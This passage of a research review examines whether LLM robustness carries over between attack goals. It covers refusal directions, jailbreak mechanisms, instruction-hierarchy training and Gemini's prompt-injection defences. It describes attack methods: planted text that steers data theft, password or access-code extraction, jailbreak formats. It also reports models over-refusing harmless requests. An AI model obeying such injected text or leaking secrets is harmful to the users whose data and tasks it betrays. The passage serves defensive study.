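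Truthfulness was a partial exception. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each of the five families. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test includes misinformation and stereotypes, which models often refuse to discuss. The drop may also come partly from measuring the refusal direction imprecisely. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used gradient search to find directions that control refusal with fewer side effects, and this reduced the drop in TruthfulQA scores by 40% on average.

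Evidence also links truthfulness to refusal, but it does not favour transfer. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found a direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations that made the model answer falsely, then pushed the activations the opposite way. At the strongest setting, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, while the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 0.8% to 74.8%. A milder push raised accuracy only to 15.6% and harmful compliance to 2.2%. They traced the conflict to some attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed to both false answers and refusals. Behaviours that share components can therefore interfere with each other, and a developer cannot tell from the overlap alone whether training on one will help or harm the other. These experiments altered activations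 directly and involved no adversarial training, so they suggest a possible mechanism but do not measure transfer.

### Later qualifications to the single direction

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions in their activations. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm. Some jailbreaks reduced only the refusal signal.

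Chua, Wu and colleagues (*HARC*, 2026) compared three jailbreak methods. A role-play prompt suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. Having another language model rewrite the request suppressed the harmfulness signal but not the refusal signal, and hiding the request in program code suppressed both. The attacker's objective was the same throughout, so even a change of method can change which part of the mechanism an attack affects. In all three cases, signs of harmfulness appeared once the model was writing its reply, though more weakly for the code attack. They then trained models to activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together on harmful requests and harmful replies, which cut the average success rate of jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B by a factor of 4.67.

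A defence based on recognizing harm could work against more attack objectives than one based on refusal phrases. It might help when an attacker asks the travel assistant to send out customers' records, because the model may represent that action as harmful too. It would help less when the attacker asks the assistant to cancel a booking, which is harmful only because the customer did not ask for it.

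Refusal is also more varied than a single direction can capture. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controlled refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, from declining hateful content to saying that a question lacks necessary information. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6.

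Despite these differences, adding any of the directions made three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters refuse more of everything, and to nearly the same effect. With the direction for harmful content erased, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests they normally decline for other reasons, such as missing information or lack of ability. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a core but also have distinct parts.

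A shared core gives some reason to expect robustness to transfer between objectives where the right response is to refuse. Training a model to refuse to give poison recipes might also make it more likely to refuse to reveal a password. But when Joad and colleagues strengthened refusal, over-refusal also rose, and at the settings they report, Gemma refused nearly all harmless prompts as well. A defence that worked only by pushing a model towards refusal would also fail to correct a false visa rule in an answer the model does give.

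The wording of the training data may affect how narrowly a model learns to refuse. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on stock refusal phrases came to rely on superficial cues. Training on the reasons for refusing, without the phrases, reduced refusals of harmless requests and rarely made the models less safe. Reasons might also carry over better to a new objective, since a reason such as protecting someone's privacy applies to more than one kind of request, but the experiment did not test this.

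### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why safety tuning fails and used them to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The paper is about jailbreaks, but both explanations are also relevant to attacks with other objectives.

The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can make these aims conflict. In one attack, the user tells the model to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. The phrase is harmless, so a model trained to follow instructions tends to write it, and a refusal would then be an unlikely continuation. On a set of 32 harmful requests, this attack worked on GPT-4 22% of the time, compared with 6% when the required opening was just "Hello!".

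Which aims conflict depends on the attacker's goal. In the poison request, the instruction conflicts with the model's safety tuning. In the hotel's email, the hotel's instruction conflicts with the customer's, and since cancelling a booking is normally harmless, training on harmful requests gives the model little reason to prefer the customer's. With endless output, there may be no opposing aim. Once the model that Geiping and colleagues attacked had left the normal chat format, it kept continuing the text. A defence that makes the model follow its safety tuning more often helps only when that tuning opposes the attack. One that makes the model less willing to obey suspicious instructions, whatever their content, could help against several goals.

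Wei and colleagues' second explanation is mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend further than its safety tuning. GPT-4 could read requests written in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, and it gave harmful replies to 34% of them when the reply was also encoded. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand such requests, so GPT-4's greater ability had created a new weakness.

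A new goal can fall outside safety tuning in the same way, even when the request is not disguised. The travel assistant can translate any text into French, including its confidential instructions. If its safety data contained only requests for dangerous information, the data included no case in which translation was the wrong response. Adding examples of the new goal might close this gap. Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will not solve the problem of competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what the training optimizes. Adding examples for every new goal may therefore fill gaps in the safety data without resolving the conflict between objectives.

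The researchers also tested other goals, using two prompts that asked for memorized personal information and two that asked the model to invent personal details about itself. Claude v1.3 resisted all four without a jailbreak. Ten jailbreak techniques got it to reveal personal information, and nine of those also got it to invent personal details. The same nine had all worked on at least one of the harmful requests. This overlap is consistent with a shared weakness.

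The failures also overlapped. None of the four role-play prompts taken from a public website produced personal information or invented details, and three of them also failed on every harmful request. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. That training may have protected the model against role-play attacks for several objectives. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same format, so it may have learned to reject the format itself, which is a form of over-refusal. The result is only suggestive, because each goal had two prompts and one success was enough to count a technique as effective.

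### A bound for wider attacks with the same goal

Some theory predicts when robustness will extend beyond the attacks used in training. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) studied image classifiers that face a larger set of changes at test time than in training. For an image $x$, the source threat model $S(x)$ is the set of altered images that the defender trains against, and the target threat model $T(x)$ is the larger set available to the real attacker, which contains all of $S(x)$. Both sets include the unaltered image. For a network $f$, the adversarial risk $L_N(f)$ is the average worst-case value of the loss $\ell$, which adversarial training tries to reduce, when the attacker can choose any image in the set $N(x)$.

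They split the network into a feature extractor $h$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier $g$, which turns those numbers into scores for the labels. The variation of the feature extractor is the average, over images, of the largest distance that an attacker can create between two sets of features:

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert\Big].$$

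If an attacker can hardly move the features, the classifier has little to go wrong on. The theorem turns this into a bound on how much the risk can grow when the attacker gets the larger set:

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

The constant $\sigma$ limits how fast the classifier's scores can change with the features, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores. The theorem assumes that both limits exist.

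For any image, the worst loss over $S(x)$ is at least the loss on the unaltered image, because that image belongs to the set. The larger set $T(x)$ therefore adds at most the difference in loss between its worst image and the unaltered one. That difference is at most $\rho\sigma$ times the distance between the two images' features, which is at most the largest feature distance within $T(x)$. Averaging over images gives the bound.

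A defender who does not know $T$ cannot measure $V(h,T)$. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that an expansion function $s$ exists such that $V(h,T)\le s(V(h,S))$. The function must be increasing and approach zero as the source variation does, so that reducing variation on known attacks also limits variation on unknown ones. They prove that such a function exists for certain linear feature extractors and standard limits on pixel changes. The assumption fails if the defender trains only on unaltered images, because the source variation is then zero for every network, however fragile. Whether such a function exists for neural networks in general is an open question. Measurements on hundreds of trained networks were consistent with a simple linear function, but Dai and colleagues warn that the bound can be loose.

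The idea still led to a useful training method. On CIFAR-10, adding a penalty for variation raised one network's accuracy under a combination of several attack types from 2.5% to 12.6%, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.8% to 72.9%.

However, the bound has the same loss $\ell$ on both sides. The attacker gains new ways to alter the image, but success still means a wrong label, so the result concerns a change of attack method and not of objective. Suppose a defender trains against objective $A$ and wants to know the risk for objective $B$, with its own loss and data. The gap splits into two parts:

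$$L^B_T-L^A_S=\big(L^B_T-L^B_S\big)+\big(L^B_S-L^A_S\big).$$

The theorem could limit the first part, where only the set of attacks grows, but it doesn't limit the second, which compares two different failures under the same attacks. Suppose the risk for harmful instructions is 0.05 after training and the theorem limits the increase from a wider set of attacks to 0.10. The risk for harmful instructions under the wider set is then at most 0.15, but the risk of leaking a password could be 0.80 even under the original attacks.

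Low variation in a model's features could still help against a new attack goal under stronger conditions. If no allowed attack moved the features much, no output that depended smoothly on them could change much either, so a model that kept secrets without an attack would also keep them under attack. But the variation would have to be low on conversations that contain secrets, and a language model cannot ignore every change in its input, because a changed sentence often calls for a different reply. Training against one objective also needs to suppress only the changes that lead to the failure it penalizes, so it may leave other features unstable.

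### A toy model of partial transfer

A hypothetical geometric model, not based on measurements of a real network, illustrates how much protection might carry over to another attack goal. Suppose an attack can add a perturbation of length 1 to a network's activations in any direction. Training against harmful instructions multiplies the perturbation's component along a direction $u$ by $k$ and leaves everything at right angles to $u$ unchanged. With $k=0.1$, this training removes 90% of the component along $u$.

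Another output, such as the tendency to reveal a password, responds to perturbations along a direction $v$, at an angle $a$ to $u$. Before training, the best attack on this output has an effect of 1. The direction $v$ has a part of length $\cos a$ along $u$, which training shrinks to $k\cos a$, and a part of length $\sin a$ at right angles, which stays the same. The best attack after training therefore has an effect of

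$$\sqrt{k^2\cos^2 a+\sin^2 a}=\sqrt{1-(1-k^2)\cos^2 a}.$$

| Angle between the two directions | Remaining sensitivity ($k=0.1$) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 30° | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 0 |

Protection falls quickly as the angle between the two directions grows. At 30°, a defence that removes 90% of the sensitivity for its own objective removes only about half for the other objective. Stronger training hardly helps, because even with $k=0$ the remaining sensitivity at 30° is 0.50. Joad and colleagues found cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between kinds of refusal, which correspond to angles of about 66° to 53°, where 92% to 80% of the sensitivity would remain. The angle between refusal and a different kind of decision, such as the decision to stop writing, could be larger.

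In this model, a static test can also exaggerate transfer. Suppose testers reuse the perturbation that most affected the second output before training, which points along $v$. At 30°, its effect falls to about 0.33, but an attacker who searches again and turns the perturbation away from $u$ achieves an effect of 0.51.

Real networks break several of these assumptions. Refusal can involve several directions at once. Training that damped all of them, or that perturbed activations more broadly, as latent adversarial training does, could protect more outputs. Directions at right angles can also affect each other. Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing one refusal direction weakened another at right angles to it in later layers, because the layers in between are not linear. An attacker who can only write text cannot produce every perturbation, and may find it hard to move activations along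 a direction to which the model is sensitive. Whether an attack succeeds also depends on how close the model already is to failing, so sensitivity alone does not determine the attack success rate.

This model's most serious omission is negative transfer, which cannot occur because damping never makes another output more sensitive. Training a real network changes many weights at once and can strengthen one pathway while weakening another, as the conflict between truthfulness and refusal in Llama-3 suggests.

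## Does training on instruction conflicts protect against attacks left out of training?

If attackers with different goals all exploit a model's tendency to obey the wrong source, training against that tendency should help even with goals absent from the training data. Researchers have trained several models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the model obeys the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict, and then tested them on attacks left out of training. These experiments are the strongest evidence that robustness can carry over to new attack objectives.

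### The original experiment

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, because a line in a search result could have as much authority as the developer's instructions. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize the developer's system message first, the user's messages second and text from tools last.

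Wallace and colleagues also trained the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with the higher ones, which they called aligned instructions. To produce examples, they split a request, such as writing a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and put the parts at different levels. The model learned to reply as if the whole request had come from the system message. Without such examples, it could have learned to ignore users altogether.

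The model learned to reply to misaligned instructions as if it had never seen them. For example, when the system message asked for a translation of text that contained a command, the researchers added a temporary instruction to treat commands in the text as data. They discarded the cases in which the command still worked, then trained the model on the remaining correct translations without the temporary instruction. For web browsing, they used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write commands that misled the first. They put these commands in search results and trained the first model to give its original answer anyway. The model also learned to decline when a user demanded the text of the system message.

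Wallace and colleagues withheld three kinds of attack from the training data: jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords or other private information from the system message, and injections through tools other than browsing. Robustness to these attacks rose by up to 34 percentage points, and robustness to jailbreaks rose by more than 30. On the main tests, most of which resembled the training data, the largest gain was 63 points. The comparison model had received similar fine-tuning on ordinary tasks but without the hierarchy examples, which makes it close to a matched control. The gains therefore probably came from the hierarchy data rather than from further training in general.

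Only some of these gains are evidence of transfer between objectives. Injections through other tools use a new delivery channel, and extracting a password is close to extracting the system message, which the training did cover. The jailbreaks were the only attacks with a clearly different objective, but according to an appendix to the paper, the testers inserted them into the system message, the highest-ranked position. Learning only to rank sources would not have helped a model resist them there. At least part of the improvement on jailbreaks therefore probably came from something else, such as a general tendency to resist text that tries to override rules.

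The over-refusal tests support this interpretation. The trained model followed most harmless instructions nearly as often as the control did, but it did worse on harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak text and on innocent questions about its system message. A model that rejects text resembling an attack can stop attacks with many goals, but it also rejects legitimate requests that look similar. Most attacks in these tests were fixed in advance, and Wallace and colleagues expected the model to remain vulnerable to stronger ones.

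### IH-Challenge

Two years later, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained GPT-5 Mini on instruction conflicts with attacks that adapted to the model during training. Their hierarchy has four roles, in the order system, developer, user and tool. They define correct behaviour by starting with the set $R_0$ of all possible replies and narrowing it one role at a time. If $A_i$ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role $i$, the set that remains after that role is

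$$R_i=R_{i-1}\cap A_i,\qquad\text{or}\quad R_i=R_{i-1}\quad\text{when no reply belongs to both } R_{i-1}\text{ and }A_i.$$

Suppose the travel assistant's system message forbids it to reveal a password. The remaining set contains every reply without the password. A customer then asks for an answer in French, which is compatible with the system message, so the set shrinks to French replies without the password. Next, the assistant reads a web page that contains an instruction to reveal the password. No reply in the set does this, so under the rule the assistant ignores the instruction and the set stays the same.

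Training a model to follow this rule is difficult because the model may fail a task when the instructions are too complicated, even if it correctly identifies which one has priority. Guo and colleagues therefore used simple tasks, such as including a given word, writing valid JSON (a standard data format) or keeping a PIN secret. They graded every reply with a short program because language-model judges make mistakes. In one case, the system message required a lower-case label and the attacker asked for a capital letter. The model correctly answered in lower case, but the judge marked the attack as successful.

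Some tasks combined two to six rules, and others required the model to extract a fact from a message and report it in a strict format. In a third group, an attacker had rewritten harmless requests to look forbidden, and refusing counted as failure. These tasks were meant to stop the model from learning shortcuts such as refusing whenever a password comes up. The researchers left out jailbreaks, because no simple program can decide reliably whether a reply is harmful.

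Each task fixed the higher-ranked instruction and left a blank for the attack. During training, a language model without safety guardrails filled the blank by writing a candidate attack, testing it on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and using the grader's result to revise it, up to a limited number of tries. GPT-5 Mini then wrote several replies to the final attack, the grader scored them, and a reinforcement learning step made the higher-scoring replies more likely. The attacker was not updated, but its attacks became harder because it tested them on a model that kept improving. The procedure is a language-model version of the min-max training that Mądry and colleagues used for image classifiers.

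The trained model, GPT-5-Mini-R, scored an average of 94.1% across 16 robustness tests, up from 84.1%. The average includes both tests that resemble the training tasks and tests that do not. The table gives individual results as failure rates, along with the relative fall in each, calculated as in the transfer formula.

| Test | Relation to the training tasks | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R | Relative fall |
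|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attacks by people | Same task types | 36.2% | 11.7% | 0.68 |
| Attempts to get past a developer's access rules (TensorTrust) | Similar tasks | 24% | 9% | 0.63 |
| Unsafe replies, with a safety policy in the prompt | New topics, stated as rules | 6.6% | 0.7% | 0.89 |
| OpenAI's internal injection test | Harmful actions by agents | 56% | 0% | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test | Rule conflicts and injections | 12% | 9% | 0.25 |
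| Conflicts between system and developer | New conversations | 14% | 14% | 0 |

Guo and colleagues hired 127 red-teamers, who could revise their attacks after each attempt and usually competed for a share of a $510 bounty. They averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 against the original, but succeeded on about a third as many tasks against the trained model.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) argues from these results that harmful replies, leaks of private information and successful prompt injections have the same root cause, which is that the model may follow the wrong instruction. This is the shared-weakness hypothesis, and if it is right, one kind of training should help with all three.

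### How much of the gain reached new objectives?

The leak results are weak evidence on whether the training protects against attacks left out of it, because the training tasks already included PINs, passwords, hidden system messages and personal data. A model that learns to protect a PIN and then protects a password has generalized, but not to a new objective. The adaptive attacks by people also used the 19 task types from training, so they show that the training worked against skilled attackers on those tasks, but not how well it would work on others.

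For the safety test, Guo and colleagues wrote a policy for each category of forbidden content and put it in the system message. A request for help with something illegal then violated a written rule, much as a request to say a banned word did during training. Training on simple rules made the model follow written rules about topics that the training did not cover, and its helpfulness remained about the same. The researchers tested the original model with and without the policy but the trained model only with it, so the results do not show how well the trained model would resist harmful requests without a policy.

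The internal injection test provides the best evidence of transfer to a distant objective. It included attempts to make an agent send malicious emails, and none of the listed training tasks concerned unauthorized actions. Failures fell from 56% to zero. But the test used a static set of attacks, and Nasr and colleagues showed with adaptive attacks that static tests can make a defence look much stronger than it is. On CyberSecEval 2, which also includes injections, the improvement was only three points.

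Training did not improve performance on conflicts between system and developer messages, although it improved performance on system-user and developer-user conflicts by 11 or 12 points each. A model that had learned the ranking as a general rule should have improved on all three. It is unclear why performance on system-developer conflicts did not improve, since some of the paper's examples put the attack in a developer message.

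Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker against the finished model. They started from a version of GPT-5 without safety guardrails and rewarded it whenever GPT-5-Mini-R broke a rule. The attacker's success rate was low at first but kept climbing as training continued. Adding a second model that checked each reply for violations slowed the attacker considerably. Hierarchy training seems to have made attacks harder to find without removing the weakness. This attacker targeted the tasks used in hierarchy training, where the defence should be strongest. Nobody has published the same test for an objective left out of that training.

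Over-refusal could also account for some of the apparent transfer. When the researchers removed the tasks that penalized unnecessary refusals, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, and so did the safety score. But the score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Judged only on robustness and safety, the much less useful version would have looked better. Training on the full set of tasks largely prevented these drops, though GPT-5-Mini-R still did somewhat worse in ordinary conversation, where its replies beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

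The published comparison also lacks a matched control, because it uses the original GPT-5 Mini as the baseline for GPT-5-Mini-R rather than a copy that had the same amount of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks.

### Training only on harmless conflicts

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) provide a control of this kind with smaller models in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train five open models to reason about which instruction took priority before replying. The 7,192 training examples covered matters such as format, length and keywords, and none were about safety. In half of them, the user's request conflicted with the system message. For example, the system message required at least eight highlighted sections, and the user asked for a meal plan without special formatting.

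The researchers then added a short list of safety rules to the system message and tested the models on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts. For Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the results separate the effects of the written rules, the extra training and the conflicts:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| Original, no safety rules | 86.7% |
| Original, with safety rules | 70.5% |
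| Original, with safety rules and a reminder of the hierarchy | 64.1% |
| Trained on compatible instructions only | 58.0% |
| Trained on compatible and conflicting instructions | 41.3% |

The last two versions had the same number of training examples, so comparing them isolates the effect of training on conflicts. Attack success fell from 58.0% to 41.3%, a relative reduction of 29%. The reduction is 36% when compared with the original model under the same prompt, but that overstates the effect of the conflicts. The model trained on conflicts still answered 97.6% of the harmless prompts, so over-refusal explains little of the difference.

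This is fairly clean evidence that training on formatting conflicts can protect against harmful requests, but the protection was partial and depended on written safety rules. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Zheng and colleagues mention testing automated attacks as future work.

The choice of baseline matters for other models too. Zheng and colleagues report an improvement of 27.6 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, but they compare the trained model with an original that lacked the reminder of the hierarchy. With the reminder, the original model's rate was 49.6%, so training lowered it by 17.8 points, to 31.8%.

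On TensorTrust, a set of prompt injections from an online game, the training lowered the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from 49.1% to 32.6%. A control model trained with random rewards had a rate of 61.2%, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the improvement.

One model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, became easier to attack. The injection success rate against this small model specialized in mathematics rose from 39.5% to 57.9%, while its score for helpful behaviour on the same benchmark rose from 33.3% to 71.7%. The original model had often failed to follow legitimate prompts, and a model that follows few instructions of any kind can appear robust. The transfer formula gives a negative transfer of −0.47, but some of this probably reflects the model's greater ability to follow instructions.

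Zheng and colleagues also tried training without the reasoning step. Jailbreak success against Qwen3-8B fell further, to 27.6%, but the model answered only 77.6% of harmless prompts. As with IH-Challenge, the version with the lowest attack success was the one that refused too much.

### Do models apply the hierarchy equally to every goal?

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested how well 32 configurations of current models follow a higher-ranked instruction when a lower-ranked one conflicts with it. In one part of the benchmark, every attack arrived in a tool's output, and each goal was presented in the same four styles. The remaining differences in results therefore come mainly from what the injected text tried to change.

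| What the injected text tried to change | Average share resisted |
|---|---|
| Which information the model disclosed | 80.3% |
| Which actions it took | 77.7% |
| The details or targets of its actions | 76.7% |
| The accuracy or completeness of its report | 66.7% |
| The user's task or the steps it required | 66.6% |
| The language or format of its reply | 49.8% |

Models resisted only 45.4% of the injections that told them to misreport what a tool had returned. The gap was especially wide for GLM 5, an open model. It resisted more than 90% of attempts to cause leaks or unauthorized actions, but only 57% of attempts to distort its reports and 38% of attempts to change its format. Such an assistant could keep the travel company's password safe and still tell customers the wrong visa rules because a web page instructed it to.

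The models were most robust where developers have the clearest reason to train them, which fits the view of Ye and colleagues that current defences rely mostly on memorized attacks. McCauley and colleagues chose mostly actions that are harmless in themselves, but they could not rule out that developers had trained against some of them. Models may also have less reason to suspect a request to change the format, because it looks innocent. Since the training of these finished models is unknown, the results cannot isolate the effect of hierarchy training. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every injection in all six categories, so uniform resistance is possible, at least against fixed attacks.

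Robustness to users did not guarantee robustness to tools either. The models followed the system message over the user in 84.6% of conflicts, but followed the user over tool output in only 69.6%. Models that did well on one usually did well on the other (the two scores correlated at 0.83), but Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% against users and 61.2% against tools.

A written warning about tool output helped some models much more than others. Without a warning, Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both resisted about 31% of injections. With a detailed warning in the system message, Grok resisted 88.9% and Nova 35.2%. Grok could apparently apply the ranking once the system message stated it, while Nova mostly could not. A defence that depends on written rules therefore needs testing on each model.

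### Attacks that violate no instruction

A hierarchy applies only when instructions conflict. Suppose the travel assistant reads a web page that contains no command but wrongly states that no visa is needed. In Guo and colleagues' formula, the page imposes no constraint, so true and false answers both remain in the set. A system message requiring accuracy would exclude the false answer, but the assistant would still have to work out that the page was wrong, because the hierarchy only determines which source to obey.

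This differs from the false reports in McCauley and colleagues' benchmark, where the injected text commanded the model to misreport. Better source ranking should help against such a command, but it gives no direct protection against a forged document that the model reads as evidence. An attacker who wants a false answer could therefore switch from commands to false claims.

The formula also allows some instructions that a customer would not want. If a web page tells the assistant to mention a particular hotel first, and neither the company nor the customer has said anything about the order, the instruction doesn't conflict with any higher-priority instruction. Taken literally, the formula requires the assistant to follow it. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by treating every instruction in tool output as misaligned, but regarded this as a simplification that later work should refine.

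*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives an example in which ignoring every such instruction would be wrong. An email asks when a company will release its next model. An assistant asked to summarize the inbox should only report the question, but one asked to answer emails should act on it, within any limits the system message sets. Kariyappa and Suh therefore count an action as a conflict if it goes beyond what the higher-ranked sources authorized, even if nobody explicitly prohibited it. This definition covers the hotel's instruction and an unwanted cancellation, but it requires the model to infer what the user would accept. Whether the model inferred this correctly is much harder to grade with a short program than whether a reply contains a PIN.

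Jailbreaks can also fall outside the hierarchy because, as Wallace and colleagues point out, they often do not conflict with any earlier instruction. The system message may not mention poisons, for example. Similarly, a request that leads to endless output violates no instruction unless someone has set a length limit. Developers can close such gaps by writing more rules, and the safety results of Guo and colleagues suggest that a trained model will follow many of them. But the developer then has to anticipate the attacker's goal when writing the system message, much as a trainer would when collecting examples.

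### Failures in reasoning models and agent software

A model can fail to apply even a clear rule. Kariyappa and Suh used the written reasoning of three models to find where they went wrong. A model may overlook the relevant instruction, notice it but wrongly prioritize another, or reason correctly and then write a reply that breaks the rule.

In one test, the system message told Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, to answer only in English, and a later message asked for French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time with one harmless exchange between the two messages, and never with eight. The model could recognize the conflict but did not check for it while answering. When the researchers asked it directly whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it detected the conflict almost every time, even in the longer conversations.

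The kind of failure depended on the attacker's goal and on the model. In conflicts over formatting and wording, longer conversations made models overlook the system's instruction more often. When the goal was to extract a secret or override a protection, most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures came after it had reasoned correctly. In one such case, a model noted that it must not reveal an access code, then agreed to describe its instructions as pseudocode and included the code. Training on short formatting conflicts may teach a model which instruction to follow without teaching it to notice every way a reply can disclose a secret.

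Separate checks helped with some of these failures. Kariyappa and Suh had the same model review its draft and rewrite it if the draft broke a higher-ranked rule. This reduced formatting and wording failures by 81% to 99% on fixed tests with three models. Against adaptive attacks on GPT-5.3, the review reduced attack success by only 30%, while checking the input for conflicts reduced it by 45%. On ordinary requests, the review added 48% to the typical response time, and the input check added 17%.

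Models also have difficulty with hierarchies more detailed than the ones they were trained on. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled instructions with up to 12 priority levels and gave models 853 tasks with openly conflicting instructions. The best models completed fewer than half the tasks correctly, and accuracy fell as the number of levels rose. Changing only how the prompt expressed the priorities lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%.

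These low scores partly reflect strict marking. A coding task had six winning style instructions on average, and a model failed the task if it broke any of them. A model that followed each of six instructions 86% of the time, independently, would pass about 40% of these tasks ($0.86^6\approx0.40$). The drop in scores as levels were added is better evidence that models have trouble with the hierarchy itself, because Zhang and colleagues kept the number of winning instructions fixed when they varied the number of levels. Learning that the system outranks the user evidently does not teach a model to compare priorities in general.

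Every version of the hierarchy also depends on correctly identifying where an instruction came from. Ye and colleagues found that, besides style, even a plain statement that a passage comes from the user can influence which source a model attributes it to. A model may therefore rank its sources correctly and still follow instructions on a web page because it attributes them to the user.

The software around a model can introduce the same error. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the software in six coding agents sometimes passes on text from an untrusted file as if it were an instruction from the user or the system. A model that follows the hierarchy will then obey that text. More hierarchy training would not correct this, because the model is already following the labels it receives. The software has to track where each piece of text came from.

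## Does training against one kind of prompt injection protect against others?

An instruction hierarchy is a general rule about which sources' instructions take priority, but many defences train the model on specific prompt injections, each paired with the correct reply. The model might learn to check where a command came from, or it might only memorize the tools, wordings and goals in those examples. Most published tests vary the tool or the attack method, and only a few recent ones vary the goal.

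### Gemini 2.5 and the held-out calendar

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 against data theft. In the tests, an attacker tries to make Gemini send them the user's private information by planting text in something Gemini retrieves for the user.

To build the training data, the researchers generated a large set of conversations with different tools, topics and pieces of private information. They then used automated attacks to find planted texts that made Gemini leak the information, and used a language model to expand these into many thousands of variants. To produce a correct reply to each attack, they added a warning to the prompt against exposing private information and kept only the replies that ignored the planted text and did what the user had asked. They fine-tuned Gemini on these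 replies and also used reinforcement learning.

Training included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The attacker wanted Gemini to send them the user's passport number in the email test, and to write it into the description of a shared event in the calendar test. The researchers used three attack methods on both. In TAP, a language model proposes attack texts in a branching search and drops the weak ones. In the actor-critic attack, one model proposes texts and another suggests improvements, guided by the target's probability of complying. Beam search adds random tokens and keeps those that raise this probability. The rates below are the share of unseen conversations in which the best text from each method obtained the passport number.

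| Tool | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 0.46 |
| Email (in training) | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 0.38 |
| Email (in training) | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 0.94 |
| Calendar (held out) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% | 0.05 |
| Calendar (held out) | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% | 0.38 |
| Calendar (held out) | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% | 1.00 |

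The TAP results suggest that the protection hardly extended beyond email, but the results for the other two methods do not fit this explanation. Actor-critic success fell by the same proportion for both tools, and beam search did worse on the held-out calendar tool. Averaged over the three methods, success fell by about 47 percentage points for both tools. But an attacker can choose the method, so the highest remaining success rate matters more than the average. That rate was 53.6% for email and 94.6% for the calendar.

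TAP still succeeded against the calendar almost every time, so the 0% for beam search does not mean that the calendar was safe. Beam search depends on small changes in the target's probabilities, and a defence can make these uninformative without removing the weakness. Shi and colleagues suspected this in earlier tests of other defences on Gemini 2.0. In 8 of 24 combinations of defence and attack, texts developed against the undefended model worked better than texts developed against the defended one.

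A static test gave a much more favourable result. Its 1,799 prompts contained attack texts optimized against Gemini 2.0 and covered five tools left out of training. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5, a relative fall of 80%, compared with 5% for the adaptive TAP attack on the calendar. The tests also differ in their tools and data, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. Shi and colleagues still write that without the adaptive attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

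These comparisons also span two generations of Gemini, with no matched control. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater capability probably helped attacks written in ordinary language succeed, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better. The training may therefore have helped more than the table suggests.

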